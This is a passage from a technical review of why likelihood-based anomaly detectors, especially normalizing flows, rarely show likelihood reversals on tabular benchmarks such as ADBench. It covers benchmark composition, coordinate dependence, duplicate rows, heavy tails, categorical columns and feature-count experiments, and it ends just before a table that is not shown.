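The flow had ten coupling layers and trained for 200 epochs. Kim and colleagues tried 27 combinations of learning rate, network width and network depth, ran each ten times on every table, and kept the combination with the highest mean AUROC over all 47 tables. They tuned the other methods the same way, except two that have no settings to tune.

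The table compares the flow with some of the other detectors. DRL and ICL are deep networks. Local outlier factor (LOF) compares the density of data around a row with the density around its neighbours. Isolation forest separates each row from the rest with random splits, and rows that need fewer splits are scored as more anomalous. PCA measures the error in reconstructing a row from a few main directions of variation.

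| Detector | Mean AUROC | Mean rank among 14 | Tables in top two | Tables ranked ninth or lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICE flow | 0.8575 | 3.74 | 40% | 6% |
| DRL | 0.8363 | 5.04 | 21% | 9% |
| ICL | 0.8208 | 5.70 | 30% | 26% |
| LOF | 0.8169 | 6.11 | 17% | 26% |
| Isolation forest | 0.8014 | 6.23 | 19% | 21% |
| PCA | 0.7715 | 7.13 | 15% | 45% |

The flow's lead over DRL is only 0.021, but if reversals were common, it would be surprising for a likelihood score even to come close to the best detectors. The result does not depend on NICE alone, since RealNVP also beats all 13 rivals, with a mean AUROC of 0.8480.

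However, the list of rivals doesn't include k-nearest neighbours (KNN), which scores a row by its distance to nearby training rows. Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues (2026) point out in *MACRODATA* that KNN came second on ADBench in a 2024 comparison with more than 20 detectors, behind a newer method that is almost the same as KNN. The flow may well be among the best detectors on ADBench, but Kim and colleagues did not test it against the strongest known ones.

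### One reversal, and a mild one

A good mean could hide a few severe failures, so the results on individual tables matter more here. The flow's AUROC fell below 0.5 on only one table, yeast, which describes proteins in yeast cells. It fell below 0.6 on four others: WPBC (breast cancer prognosis), vertebral (measurements of the spine), ALOI (features of object photographs) and speech (features of recordings).

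| Table | Flow | Best rival | Rivals below 0.5, of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| yeast | 0.465 | 0.632 | 8 |
| WPBC | 0.505 | 0.585 | 8 |
| ALOI | 0.548 | 0.697 | 1 |
| vertebral | 0.548 | 0.638 | 9 |
| speech | 0.580 | 0.589 | 7 |

Yeast barely meets the definition of a likelihood reversal. The anomaly has the higher likelihood in 53.5% of pairs, compared with about 94% when a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 scores house numbers. The reversal on yeast was slightly stronger with a second type of flow, the masked autoregressive flow (MAF), which transforms each feature using the ones before it. Its AUROC was 0.436. MAF trained stably on only seven tables, and yeast was the only one with an AUROC below 0.5.

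Most of these tables are hard for every method. On yeast, eight other methods also score below 0.5, including PCA and isolation forest, which don't compute a likelihood. Across all 47 tables, PCA scores below 0.5 on six, isolation forest on five and LOF on four. By this count, the flow's likelihood ranks anomalies the wrong way round less often than several standard detectors do.

Only one of the 47 tables showed a reversal. If these were a random sample of all tables, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would still extend up to about 11%. The real uncertainty is larger, because the tables are not a random sample and some are closely related.

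Counting failures by table can also miss reversals within a table, because AUROC averages over all the anomalies. Suppose a table has two equally common kinds of fraud. If the flow detects one perfectly but usually assigns the other higher likelihood than normal data, with an AUROC of 0.1, the overall AUROC is 0.55. Tables with an AUROC just above 0.5, and some with higher scores, could contain such mixtures.

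The typicality test flags unusually high likelihoods as well as low ones, so it should help wherever many anomalies have high likelihoods. This makes it a partial check on whether they do. When Kim and colleagues applied it to the same trained flows, mean AUROC fell from 0.8575 to 0.8184, and the share of tables on which the method ranked ninth or lower rose from 6% to 30%. On almost every table, the test either made little difference or clearly hurt detection, presumably because it flagged the most ordinary normal rows. The exception was yeast, where AUROC improved by about 8%. These results suggest that some anomalies in yeast have unusually high likelihoods, but that such anomalies are not a large group in most of the other tables.

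### The criterion for a counterintuitive failure

Kim and colleagues do not treat yeast as a genuine failure of likelihood, because they judge failure relative to other detectors. Their criterion for a "counterintuitive" failure compares the flow with its k rivals and requires two things:

(number of rivals with a higher AUROC than the flow) / k > β

(smallest lead among those rivals) > γ

The first condition is that most rivals do better, and the second is that every rival that does better leads by a wide margin. Glow's reversal on CIFAR-10 against SVHN clearly meets both conditions, since Kim and colleagues cite other detectors that score above 0.9 on that pair.

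No tested combination of β (from 8/13 to 12/13) and γ (from 0.3 to 0.6) flagged any of the 47 tables. The result was the same with only the shallow rivals or only the deep ones.

With γ at 0.3 or more, nothing could have qualified in this check, whatever the value of β, because the largest lead that any rival had over the flow on any table was 0.1663. That lead was on yeast and belonged to DeepSVDD, a network that scores rows by their distance from a learned centre. Kim and colleagues note that using the average or largest lead instead of the smallest makes no difference. The 0.1663 figure is still useful because it means that none of these 13 detectors was ever far ahead of the flow.

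Kim and colleagues also lowered γ to 0.002 and still found no failures. Lymphography was the first table to count as a failure, once γ dropped below 0.001. But the flow's AUROC on Lymphography is 0.975, so the criterion is not measuring reversals.

This odd result has two causes. First, even the lowest value of β requires at least nine of the 13 rivals to beat the flow, which happens only on Lymphography. The other 46 tables, including yeast, where seven rivals do better, are therefore excluded before γ is applied. Second, γ is compared with the smallest lead among the rivals that beat the flow. If a flow had an AUROC of 0.06, twelve rivals had 0.95 and one had 0.07, the smallest lead would be 0.01. With γ at 0.3, this would not count as a failure, although the flow's result would be about as bad as the reversal on house numbers. On yeast, the smallest lead was 0.0002.

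The criterion also measures how a flow compares with other detectors, not whether its likelihoods are reversed. If a flow scored 0.6 on a table where every other detector scored 0.95, the criterion would count a counterintuitive failure even though normal rows usually had the higher likelihood. If every detector scored 0.2, it would count no failure, although the likelihoods were strongly reversed. The literal count avoids these problems because it doesn't depend on other detectors, and its only threshold, 0.5, is part of the definition of a reversal. Comparing detectors is still useful afterwards for deciding whether a reversal is specific to likelihood, and on yeast it mostly isn't.

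### What kind of anomalies ADBench contains

Reversals may be rare because of the anomalies in ADBench rather than anything about tables. If most of those anomalies are more spread out than the normal rows, rather than simpler, as images of house numbers are, a likelihood test should detect them even if tables resembled images in every other way.

Ding and colleagues argue that this is largely the case. Their evidence is indirect and comes from the detectors that do best on ADBench. The top method in the 2024 comparison, diffusion time estimation (DTE), treats a test row x as a normal row with Gaussian noise added and estimates how much noise there is. With d features and training rows x₀, the probability of a noise variance σ² is proportional to

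σ^(−d) Σ exp(−‖x − x₀‖² / 2σ²)

where the sum runs over the training rows. The nearest rows dominate this sum, so the simplest version of DTE ranks rows by their average squared distance to their nearest neighbours. That is why it performs so much like KNN.

A third method, FoMo-0D, is a network pretrained entirely on synthetic tables. The normal rows in these tables are drawn from mixtures of Gaussians, and the anomalies from the same mixtures with inflated variances. Over all 57 ADBench datasets, FoMo-0D's results did not differ significantly from those of KNN. Ding and colleagues conclude that ADBench mostly contains "global" outliers, which stand out across many features at once and resemble Gaussian noise.

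When both distributions are Gaussian, a model of the narrower one assigns lower likelihood, on average, to data from the wider one, regardless of the number of features. A benchmark full of anomalies that are more spread out than the normal data therefore cannot test whether having few features protects tables from reversals.

The same problem affects another experiment by Kim and colleagues, who created four kinds of artificial anomalies from Satellite, one of the ADBench tables. The flow detected all four, with AUROCs of at least 0.99. "Local" anomalies had five times the covariance of the normal rows, and "global" ones were uniform over a slightly enlarged range. "Dependency" anomalies had similar values in each column but no relations between columns, which also increases entropy. "Clustered" anomalies had the usual spread but a shifted centre. None of the four was narrower than the normal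 data, so none resembled the images of house numbers.

But Wilt, a table whose anomalies are diseased trees in satellite images, looks like an exception to this argument. Two of the other methods, COPOD and ECOD, score a row by how extreme its values are relative to the training data. They reached AUROCs of only 0.344 and 0.394 on Wilt, so the diseased trees tend to have less extreme values than the healthy ones. PCA did worse, at 0.291. The flow scored 0.907, although one might expect likelihood to reverse under these conditions. Presumably the diseased trees don't follow the relations between columns that the flow has learned. One table is thin evidence, but Wilt is more informative about reversals than many of the easy tables.

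Ding and colleagues also complain that some ADBench tables are near-duplicates, such as Satellite and Satimage-2. They add that most algorithms score above 0.9 on some tables, including thyroid and fraud, but close to chance on yeast, vertebral and speech, and that results on the wine table are unreliable because it has only ten anomalies. Nearly half the datasets have fewer than 20 features, which leaves few wide tables in which to look for the failures the theory predicts. Kim and colleagues accept that differences in domain, type of anomaly and difficulty may also contribute to the rarity of failures.

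### Tuning and clean training data

Kim and colleagues chose the flow's settings by its AUROC on the same test rows used for the final results. Choosing settings this way requires labelled anomalies, which users normally lack, and favours settings under which few tables reverse. The count of one reversal therefore applies to the best of 27 settings.

Some evidence suggests that the choice of setting matters little. When Kim and colleagues picked the best setting separately for each table, the flow's mean AUROC rose by only 0.012, to 0.869, while DRL's rose by 0.023, to 0.860. This cut the flow's lead by more than half and left the flow ninth or lower on 11% of tables, compared with 6% for DRL. However, both ways of choosing favour the flow, so we can't tell from this comparison how many reversals the worst of the 27 settings would produce.

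Training on normal rows alone also gives a detector an advantage in tests that it usually lacks in practice, since real records usually contain some undetected faults or fraud. Kim and colleagues measured the effect on three tables by adding anomalies to the training data. Raising contamination from 1% to 5% lowered AUROC modestly, from 0.905 to 0.875 on annthyroid, from 0.903 to 0.862 on cardio and from 0.920 to 0.901 on letter. All three scores stayed far above 0.5, the level below which the ranking of normal and anomalous rows would be reversed.

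### Density methods on thousands of tables

Ding and colleagues built MacrOData, a much larger benchmark of 2,446 datasets in three parts. OddBench has 790 real tables with labelled faults, fraud, attacks and similar events. OvRBench has 856 tables made from classification data, treating the largest class as normal and a sample of the others as anomalies. SynBench has 800 synthetic tables. Ding and colleagues kept only the real tables on which a classifier trained with labels reached an AUROC of at least 0.6 or otherwise separated the anomalies from the normal rows. This removes tables on which no method could be expected to work.

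They did not test a normalizing flow, but they tested a simpler density model, an ensemble of Gaussian mixtures called EGMM. It had the best average rank on precision and recall of all the classical and deep detectors.

| Detector | Type | Average rank among 14 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OutFormer | pretrained on synthetic tables | 4.84 | 0.69 |
| EGMM | density model | 4.88 | 0.68 |
| DTE | nearest neighbours | 6.12 | 0.59 |
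| LOF | local density comparison | 6.20 | 0.58 |
| KNN | nearest neighbours | 6.68 | 0.55 |
| Isolation forest | random splits | 9.56 | 0.34 |

OutFormer was significantly better than EGMM in a paired test, although their ranks were nearly equal. Still, EGMM won 68% of its comparisons over thousands of datasets, so it can hardly be reversing on a large share of them. Ding and colleagues averaged each classical detector over a grid of settings instead of reporting its best one, so tuning on test labels does not explain the result. EGMM also outranks KNN on this benchmark, which they designed to go beyond the noise-like outliers of ADBench.

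This success is partly due to how the benchmark was built. Some of the SynBench tables come from Gaussian mixtures, and Ding and colleagues label their rows as normal or anomalous partly by likelihood under the mixture, so a density model should do well on them. Ranks also don't show how often reversals occur, since a detector can rank first on a table where every method has an AUROC below 0.5.

### Repeated rows

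Tables also often contain exact copies of the same row, a problem that is rare with photographs. A row that appears 500 times may represent 500 separate purchases, or one purchase that a faulty database operation copied. Deng (2026), in *When Identical Rows Disagree*, looked for exact copies in the 690 public OddBench datasets. In 355 of them, some rows appeared in both the training and the test data. In 137, at least one anomaly in the test data was identical to a normal row in the training data.

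Duplicate rows affect likelihood because a density model learns how often each row occurs. If distinct rows occur twice on average and one row occurs ten times, that row's share of the training data is five times what it would be without duplicates. An anomaly identical to that row will receive a high likelihood, and no change to the model or the score can separate the two without more information. Duplicates can also inflate a detector's test results. When the same normal row occurs in both halves of a random split, the model is partly tested on rows it trained on.

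For each of 690 datasets, Deng calculated the highest AUROC that any fixed score based on the released columns could reach. This limit was below 0.95 on 17 datasets and below 0.90 on seven, so identical rows with conflicting labels rarely make good detection impossible. Counting duplicate rows has a larger effect on measured results. Deng scored four detectors with every row counted, then with each distinct combination of row and label counted once. AUROC changed by at least 0.05 on 50 to 61 datasets, depending on the detector.

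One of the four, HBOS, is close to a simple likelihood test because it combines a histogram density for each column as though the columns were independent. Its mean AUROC was 0.673 with every row counted and 0.668 with copies removed from the evaluation. The AUROC on some individual tables changed more than the mean, and such changes could move a borderline table such as yeast across 0.5. Deng's audit covered OddBench, so it does not show how many copies the 47 ADBench tables contain.

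## Feature types, value ranges and the choice of coordinates

A table can record the same income in dollars, in thousands of dollars or as a logarithm. All three carry the same information, but ranking the rows by likelihood does not always give the same order for each.

### How a change of coordinates reorders likelihoods

If an invertible function f turns each row x into f(x), the log density of the new data is

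log p_new(f(x)) = log p(x) − log |det J(x)|

where J is the Jacobian of f. Converting dollars to thousands divides every value by 1,000, so every log density rises by log 1,000, or 6.91. The order of the rows stays the same, and so does AUROC. Rescaling a column by its median and interquartile range, as Kim and colleagues did, is equally harmless to an exact density. It can still affect how well a flow trains, and it matters a great deal to detectors based on distance, where a column in dollars would swamp a column in years.

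Taking logarithms is different because it stretches small values and compresses large ones. Suppose a column follows a standard lognormal distribution, so its logarithm is a standard Gaussian.

| Value | Density | Density after taking logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Suppose the normal rows follow a standard lognormal distribution, whose density peaks at 0.37, and the model matches that density exactly. If every anomaly had the value 0.37, the anomalies would score higher than all the normal rows, and AUROC would be 0. Taking logarithms turns the distribution into a Gaussian and puts the anomalies one standard deviation from its centre. If the model matches this density exactly too, the 68% of normal rows closer to the centre score higher than the anomalies, so AUROC is 0.68.

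Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show how far this can go. They start from a principle: given unlimited data and a perfect model, whether something is an anomaly should not depend on how it was recorded. A perfect classifier meets this standard, since it gives a picture the same label whether the file is a bitmap or a JPEG. Density does not. For any continuous score s that stays above some positive number, there is an invertible map that makes the density at every point equal to s. In one dimension the map is

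f(x) = ∫ p(t) / s(t) dt

The coordinate change has slope p/s, so dividing the density p by that slope gives the new density, s. With more features, changing one coordinate this way is enough. In one dimension, setting s to 1 makes the coordinate change the cumulative distribution function, which makes the data uniform. Every row then has the same likelihood, and the typicality test accepts everything.

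A second result applies to models, such as flows, that map data to a fixed distribution. Le Lan and Dinh show how to swap the densities of an inlier and an outlier without changing the overall distribution, provided the data have at least two features. They first map the data to a uniform distribution, then rotate a region containing the two points. The rotation is half a turn at the points and decreases to zero at the region's edge, so the points swap places. Rotation preserves volume, so the data stay uniform, and inverting the first map restores the original distribution. We therefore cannot infer which inputs land near the centre from the fact that a flow maps its training data to a Gaussian.

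Ordinary image modelling also involves a choice of coordinates. In *Masked Autoregressive Flow for Density Estimation*, Papamakarios, Pavlakou and Murray (2017) fitted flows to pixels after applying the logit function, log(u/(1 − u)), which stretches both ends of the intensity range. With their CIFAR-10 settings, converting the densities back to pixel intensities raises the log-likelihood of an all-black image by about 7,200 bits relative to a mid-grey one, more than twice the average gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10 in the 2018 experiments. Real photographs would usually shift by less because they contain a mixture of intensities.

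### Coordinates as an assumption about anomalies

Le Lan and Dinh generated 15,625 coloured pixels to show the problem in familiar coordinates. Nearly all were close to black, about one in a thousand was white, and one in ten thousand was a particular dark grey. The near-black pixels were spread over a region 1,000 times as large as the white region, so both groups had a density of about 0.001, compared with 0.0001 for the dark grey. A person would pick out the white pixels, but likelihood and typicality tests flag only the grey ones. Neither choice is simply wrong, because the grey pixels are rarer and the white ones are further from the rest.

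A density can be read as the ratio of the data distribution to a background that is uniform in the chosen coordinates, an interpretation Le Lan and Dinh credit to Bishop. A background that is uniform in dollars is not uniform in log dollars, so taking logarithms changes the implicit assumption about where anomalies come from. Dividing by an explicit background density removes the dependence on coordinates, because the Jacobian cancels, but someone still has to choose the background. In the lognormal example, a background with twice the spread on the log scale gives a ratio of 1.37 at the value 0.37 and 2 at the value 1, with or without logarithms.

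The propositions rule out a guarantee that density scoring works, but they do not show that it fails in the coordinates people actually use, which are not designed to fool a detector. Le Lan and Dinh also assume that the true density is positive everywhere, which excludes disjoint supports. They defend this assumption by noting that even slight Gaussian noise would make CIFAR-10 and SVHN overlap.

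Coordinate dependence also poorly explains the difference between images and tables. People choose a separate scale for each column of a table, while all pixels share one intensity scale, so the choice of coordinates should be at least as arbitrary for tables, yet reversals are rare there. Coordinates still affect which data counts as simple, because changing them changes entropy differences but not KL divergence.

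### Value ranges

Pixel values lie between 0 and 255 in both training and out-of-distribution images. If they were spread evenly over that range, the most extreme values would be only 1.7 standard deviations from the mean, where a Gaussian's log density is just 1.5 below its peak. Many table columns have no such limits. An income ten standard deviations above the mean lowers a Gaussian log density by 50, which can outweigh small gains in many other columns. In MINIBOONE, for example, Papamakarios and colleagues found 11 rows with the value −1,000 in every column and removed them as obvious outliers.

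This advantage for tables is inferred from the likelihood formula. Kim and colleagues list value ranges among the differences between images and tables, but they use correlation to represent these differences and do not vary the ranges separately.

COPOD and ECOD, the two detectors that look for extreme values in single columns, had mean AUROCs of 0.747 and 0.743 on the 47 ADBench tables, well below the flow's. But ECOD scored above 0.9 on at least 15 of them, which is indirect evidence that unusual values in single columns are often enough to detect anomalies. The table gives AUROCs for a few contrasting cases.

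| Table | COPOD | ECOD | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| breastw | 0.994 | 0.990 | 0.984 |
| cardio | 0.922 | 0.935 | 0.917 |
| mammography | 0.906 | 0.906 | 0.876 |
| magicgamma | 0.681 | 0.639 | 0.886 |
| optdigits | 0.682 | 0.604 | 0.921 |
| letter | 0.559 | 0.572 | 0.926 |

On the first three tables, the flow does no better than checking each column for extreme values. On the letter table, that check is little better than chance, so the flow's success there must come mostly from relations between columns or from gaps inside their usual ranges. Value ranges therefore probably explain some of the flow's success on tables, but clearly not all.

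The range penalty also depends on the choice of coordinates. If an analyst replaces each income with its rank among the training incomes, an income of ten billion dollars ranks right next to the largest training income, and the penalty disappears. COPOD and ECOD also start from ranks but, unlike a uniform density, they treat closeness to the end of the ranking as evidence of an anomaly.

### Heavy-tailed columns

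Large penalties for values far from the mean cause false alarms when normal rows also contain such values. A Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom has heavy tails. Its log density ten scale units from the center is only 7 below the peak, compared with 50 for a Gaussian at ten standard deviations. A flow that maps a heavy-tailed column to a Gaussian must learn to compress the tails from the few training rows that fall there.

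Heavy tails cause little trouble for a perfect model. Kim and colleagues work through the Pareto distribution, a common model of wealth, with tail exponent α. Its log density falls only with the logarithm of the value, so the variance of the log density is finite and equals (1 + 1/α)². When α is 1, this variance is 4, although the variance of the feature itself is infinite. Their result on how AUROC shrinks with dimension requires the log density to have a limited variance, so heavy tails alone do not invalidate it.

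Livernoche, Zan and Rabbany (2026), in *Kurtosis-Guided Denoising Score Matching for Tabular Anomaly Detection*, deal with the shortage of training data in the tails by adding noise. Their network learns the gradient of the log density from noisy rows, and the length of the gradient serves as the anomaly score, because the density is usually steepest, in relative terms, where data are sparse. With too little noise, the network learns nothing about the sparse regions where anomalies lie. Too much noise blurs the difference between normal and anomalous rows. They therefore set the noise separately for each column j:

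σⱼ = 0.5 × (1 + 0.33 × (κⱼ − 3)), kept between 0.1 and 2

Here κ is the kurtosis, the average fourth power of the standardised values, which is larger for heavier tails. A Gaussian column has a kurtosis of 3 and receives noise of 0.5, a uniform column has 1.8 and receives 0.30, and a Laplace column has 6 and receives about 1. Before computing κ, the method rearranges the column's histogram with the tallest bar in the middle and the others declining on both sides, which stops skew from distorting the result.

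The formula comes from finding the least noise that moves a row's value from the middle of a column into its tail with a fixed probability. This noise is proportional to the distance to the tail, which increases roughly linearly with kurtosis for near-Gaussian distributions. A slope of 0.33 corresponds to a tail containing about one value in a thousand.

Across all 57 ADBench datasets, the method's mean area under the precision–recall curve was 0.627, compared with 0.584 for the same approach with equal noise for every column and 0.594 for the best competing method. Adjusting for tails evidently helps this kind of detector, but the result is only indirect evidence about likelihood, because the score is the length of a gradient. Unlike an exact likelihood ranking, a ranking by raw gradient length can change with the units, since converting dollars to thousands of dollars multiplies the gradient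 for that column by 1,000. The gradient is also zero at a peak of the density, so an anomaly there would be scored as normal, as it would be by a likelihood test.

### Repeated values and redundant columns

Continuous densities have a more basic problem when a column contains the same value many times. Suppose 90% of rows have exactly zero in some column and the rest are spread evenly between 0 and 10. A model can spread the 90% over an interval of width 0.001 around zero, which gives a density of 900, or over a width of 0.000001, which gives 900,000. Each tenfold narrowing adds about 2.1 to the average log-likelihood, so training has no best solution.

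The nonzero values in this example have a density of 0.01. Zeros are nine times as common as all nonzero values combined, a difference of 2.2 on the log scale, but the log density of a zero is higher by 11.4 with the wider interval and by 18.3 with the narrower one. If an anomalous row has a zero in this column, the extra log density can hide serious errors elsewhere in the row.

The extreme case is a constant column, which gives all normal rows the same bonus and leaves their order unchanged, but gives a new row with any other value an enormous penalty. Duplicate columns have the same effect because the difference between them is always zero. So does any column that can be computed from the others. When Papamakarios and colleagues subtracted the mean from small image patches, they also discarded one pixel from each patch, presumably because the remaining pixels then determine it.

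They cleaned their tables for the same reason, dropping discrete columns and any column with a correlation above 0.98 with another to avoid trivially high densities. They removed five columns with too many recurring values from HEPMASS, leaving 21, and seven from MINIBOONE, leaving 43. Kirichenko and colleagues reported 15 features for HEPMASS and 50 for MINIBOONE, so the two groups did not use the same columns. The seven columns removed from MINIBOONE may still have been present in Kirichenko and colleagues' later experiment, since 43 plus 7 is 50. For HEPMASS, at least, the experiment that found no reversal was run without some of the columns most likely to cause one.

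Kim and colleagues' coupling layers needed an even number of features, so they added a column of zeros to tables with an odd number. Normal and anomalous rows share the zeros, so the column does not directly favour either group.

NICE, the main flow used by Kim and colleagues, also has some protection against spikes because its volume term is constant and so cannot greatly raise the log density of one repeated value alone. Once its scaling factors are fitted, no row's log density can exceed the training average by more than half the number of features, or 5 for a table with ten columns. RealNVP and MAF have no such limit. Repeated values might therefore explain why MAF trained stably on only seven tables, though Kim and colleagues did not identify the cause.

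### Noise, one-hot coding and discrete models

Dequantization, which adds uniform noise to pixel values, also works for discrete columns. For a column of whole numbers, the noise is usually uniform between 0 and 1, so a value k spreads over the interval from k to k + 1. The model's probability for k is its density integrated over that interval, and the average log density there cannot exceed the log of this probability. The column's average log-likelihood therefore cannot exceed zero. In a 0/1 column with 90% zeros, a well-fitted model gives zeros a density of 0.9 and ones a density of 0.1. The logs of these densities differ by 2.2, which is the log of the true 9-to-1 odds.

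Noise works less well when a column has both a repeated value and a continuous spread. In a table of household power use, Papamakarios and colleagues added enough noise to make identical values unlikely, but too little to change the data noticeably. Even so, they dropped one column with many exact zeros because it could have caused arbitrarily large density spikes. In the earlier example, noise of width 0.001 would limit the density at zero to 900, but this limit depends on the chosen width.

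Numbering a dozen regions from 1 to 12 imposes an order that does not exist. One-hot coding avoids this by replacing the column with 12 columns, one per region, and putting a 1 in the matching column and 0 in the others. These columns are discrete and always sum to one, and either property can let a continuous density grow without limit. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion and Flow Matching Models for Tabular Data*, point out that one-hot coding also greatly increases the number of features. The extra features do not necessarily add independent directions of variation. On a table of credit card clients, Kim and colleagues estimated an intrinsic dimension of six with either numbered categories or one-hot coding.

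A discrete model, such as the probabilistic circuit used to test batches of table rows, avoids spikes by giving each category a probability, which cannot exceed one. However, these probabilities depend on how the categories are defined. Splitting "card payment" into two brands of card gives each brand a lower probability than the original category, even though the payments are the same. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that their change-of-variables argument does not apply directly to discrete data, but they regard the choice of categories as a similar problem.

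### Mixed columns and rows written as text

Li and colleagues distinguish tables with several types of column from single columns that mix types. For example, an income column might contain both numbers and the entry "refused". In a mixed column, even a change of units can reverse which of two entries scores higher. Suppose 10% of entries are "refused" and a typical income has a density of 0.00001 per dollar. In dollars, "refused" scores higher, at 0.1. In millions of dollars, the typical income has a density of 10 and scores higher. In a purely numerical column, the same conversion would multiply every density by the same factor and leave the order unchanged.

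Writing the whole row as text avoids combining probabilities with densities, because language models assign probabilities to tokens, which are short pieces of text. The log-likelihood of a sentence therefore cannot exceed zero. Categories also need no numerical code. GReaT, one of the methods that Li and colleagues survey, turns each row into a sentence and trains a GPT language model on these sentences to generate synthetic rows. AnoLLM uses a language model to score rows for anomaly detection.

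The text format then plays the role of coordinates. Writing 0.5 as 0.500 can add tokens and change the score, although the number is the same. Le Lan and Dinh include tokenization among the arbitrary choices that affect probabilities. Li and colleagues add that converting rows to text can lose information, requires more computation and may produce text too long for the model to process.

### Results on mainly categorical tables

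Kim and colleagues tested their flow on four tabular datasets with mostly categorical features, using simple preprocessing such as one-hot coding. Three come from ADBench: census records, a bank's marketing campaign, and InternetAds, which describes images on web pages. The fourth, nsl-kdd, contains network connections, some of them attacks. The table compares the flow's AUROC with the best of six other deep detectors on three of these datasets. MCM hides some of a row's values and predicts them from the rest.

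| Table | Flow | Best other deep detector |
|---|---|---|
| census | 0.719 | 0.748 (MCM) |
| campaign | 0.806 | 0.799 (MCM) |
| nsl-kdd | 0.960 | 0.946 (DRL) |

On InternetAds, the flow scored 0.875 and local outlier factor scored 0.828. None of the four tables shows a reversal, although some detectors that do not use likelihood fell below 0.5. Isolation forest scored 0.424 on InternetAds, ICL scored 0.392 on census, and GOAD, which learns to recognise transformations of the data, scored 0.284 on campaign.

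The four tables show that a flow can detect anomalies in categorical data even though its likelihood has no proper maximum there, but they are too few to establish that continuous densities are safe to use on such data. NICE limits how far a row's density can rise above the average, which may have helped. The results might be worse with a flow that can build a tall spike around each common combination of categories.

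## Number of features, correlation or network design: tests of the rival causes

Images usually have more features than tables, and those features are more strongly correlated. People also usually model images with convolutional networks. Kim and colleagues attribute the rarity of reversals on tables to the first two differences and suggest that fully connected networks also help. Testing these causes separately requires changing one factor while holding the others fixed, but most experiments so far change at least two at once.

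### Cutting images down to a few components

Kim and colleagues reduced each image to between 30 and 1,024 numbers with independent component analysis (ICA), which describes an image as a sum of patterns (components) whose strengths are as independent as possible. They chose ICA because their dimension theorems assume independent features. They trained a RealNVP with 16 coupling layers and fully connected networks on these numbers. The table gives AUROCs by number of components.

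| Training data / OOD data | 1,024 | 512 | 256 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.231 | 0.292 | 0.298 | 0.314 |
| CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 0.084 | 0.116 | 0.204 | 0.349 |
| CelebA / SVHN | 0.121 | 0.178 | 0.275 | 0.471 |
| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 0.399 | 0.404 | 0.469 | 0.673 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0.992 | 0.984 | 0.949 | 0.852 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-100 | 0.993 | 0.954 | 0.914 | 0.862 |
| SVHN / CelebA | 0.998 | 0.981 | 0.972 | 0.948 |

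The three reversals against SVHN weaken as the number of components falls, but none disappears. With 30 components, which is no more than many tables have, an SVHN house number still scores higher than a CIFAR-10 photograph in 69% of pairs. Having few features therefore does not, alone, prevent a clear reversal.

The reversal between CIFAR-10 and CelebA does disappear. However, Kim and colleagues had classed CelebA as having the higher entropy, so their theorems predict neither the reversal at 1,024 components nor the improvement at 30. The researchers suggest the two entropies are too close for the theorems to apply.

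For models trained on SVHN, AUROC falls as components are removed. Kim and colleagues see the opposite trends as support for their theorems, in which extra features widen an existing gap, whatever its direction. But losing information would have much the same effect, because any two datasets become harder to tell apart with fewer measurements. Running a second detector on the same components would help to decide between these explanations. If a nearest-neighbour method still separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN well with 30 components, the AUROC of 0.314 would reflect a failure of likelihood rather than indistinguishable data.

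Dropping components also changes the kind of information that remains. Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variance, and found similar trends. In photographs, the low-variance directions that PCA drops first mostly hold fine detail. SVHN images have little fine detail, so their values in those directions lie unusually close to the centre, where density is high. Dropping these directions therefore reduces the number of features and removes much of the difference in smoothness between the datasets. Dropping components at random would better isolate the effect of the number of features.

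With 1,024 components, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN was 0.126 with PCA and 0.231 with ICA. ICA software usually just applies a linear transformation to the leading principal components. If that happened here, an exact density would rank the images identically in both cases, so the 0.105 difference would come entirely from how well the flows fit. That difference is larger than the 0.083 gained on this pair by cutting the ICA components from 1,024 to 30.

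### Smaller images and wider tables

Kim and colleagues also shrank the images and trained a convolutional Glow on them. Going from 32×32 to 16×16 pixels cuts the number of features from 3,072 to 768. AUROC against SVHN rose from 0.072 to 0.359 for CIFAR-10, from 0.085 to 0.445 for CIFAR-100 and from 0.154 to 0.306 for CelebA. At 8×8 pixels, the AUROC for CelebA passed 0.5.

For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the gains at 16×16 pixels were larger than in the component experiment, even though far more features remained. For CelebA, the gain was smaller. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the reversal was milder with 768 pixel values than with 30 components. The two experiments used different flows, so the comparison is rough, but the number of features does not determine how severe a reversal is.

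One result contradicts the theorems, which imply that AUROC should fall as the images shrink. For a model trained on SVHN and tested on CelebA, it rose from 0.985 to 0.998. Kim and colleagues suggest that resizing strengthens the correlation between neighbouring pixels and so lowers the entropy of images with complex textures.

Shrinking an image seems more likely to have the opposite effect and lower the correlation between neighbouring pixels. Suppose the correlation between two pixels in a row is multiplied by ρ with each step between them. Averaging the pixels in pairs changes the correlation between neighbours from ρ to ρ(1 + ρ)/2, which is lower for any ρ between 0 and 1. For example, 0.9 becomes 0.855. Neighbours then predict each other less well, and smooth foreign images lose part of their advantage. The resizing results therefore support the local-structure explanation at least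 as much as the dimension explanation.

The direct evidence about dimension is weak for tables. Kim and colleagues took InternetAds, the widest table in ADBench with 1,555 features, reduced it to 500 principal components, and then removed more. The flow's AUROC rose from 0.818 with 500 components to 0.858 with 450, then fell to 0.824 with 375. Over the same range, the AUROC of MCM, a detector that predicts hidden values, fell from 0.724 to 0.698. The flow did best on the original 1,555 features, with an AUROC of 0.875. Kim and colleagues accept that this experiment is inconclusive.

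Comparing different tables does not suggest that width causes reversals either. The only reversal was on yeast, which has eight columns. Musk, a table describing molecules, has 166 columns, and the flow's AUROC on it was 1.000.

Emmott, Das and colleagues (2015), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem*, ran a controlled test of extra columns. They built 25,685 benchmarks from 19 real datasets, varying how hard the anomalies were to recognise, how rare and how tightly clustered they were, and how many irrelevant columns the data contained. They made each irrelevant column by drawing values at random from an existing column, so the new values were realistic but gave no information about which rows were anomalous. At the highest setting for irrelevant columns, a benchmark had about four times its original number of columns.

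They averaged AUROC on a logit scale, which stretches differences near 0 and 1. The table converts those averages back to AUROC.

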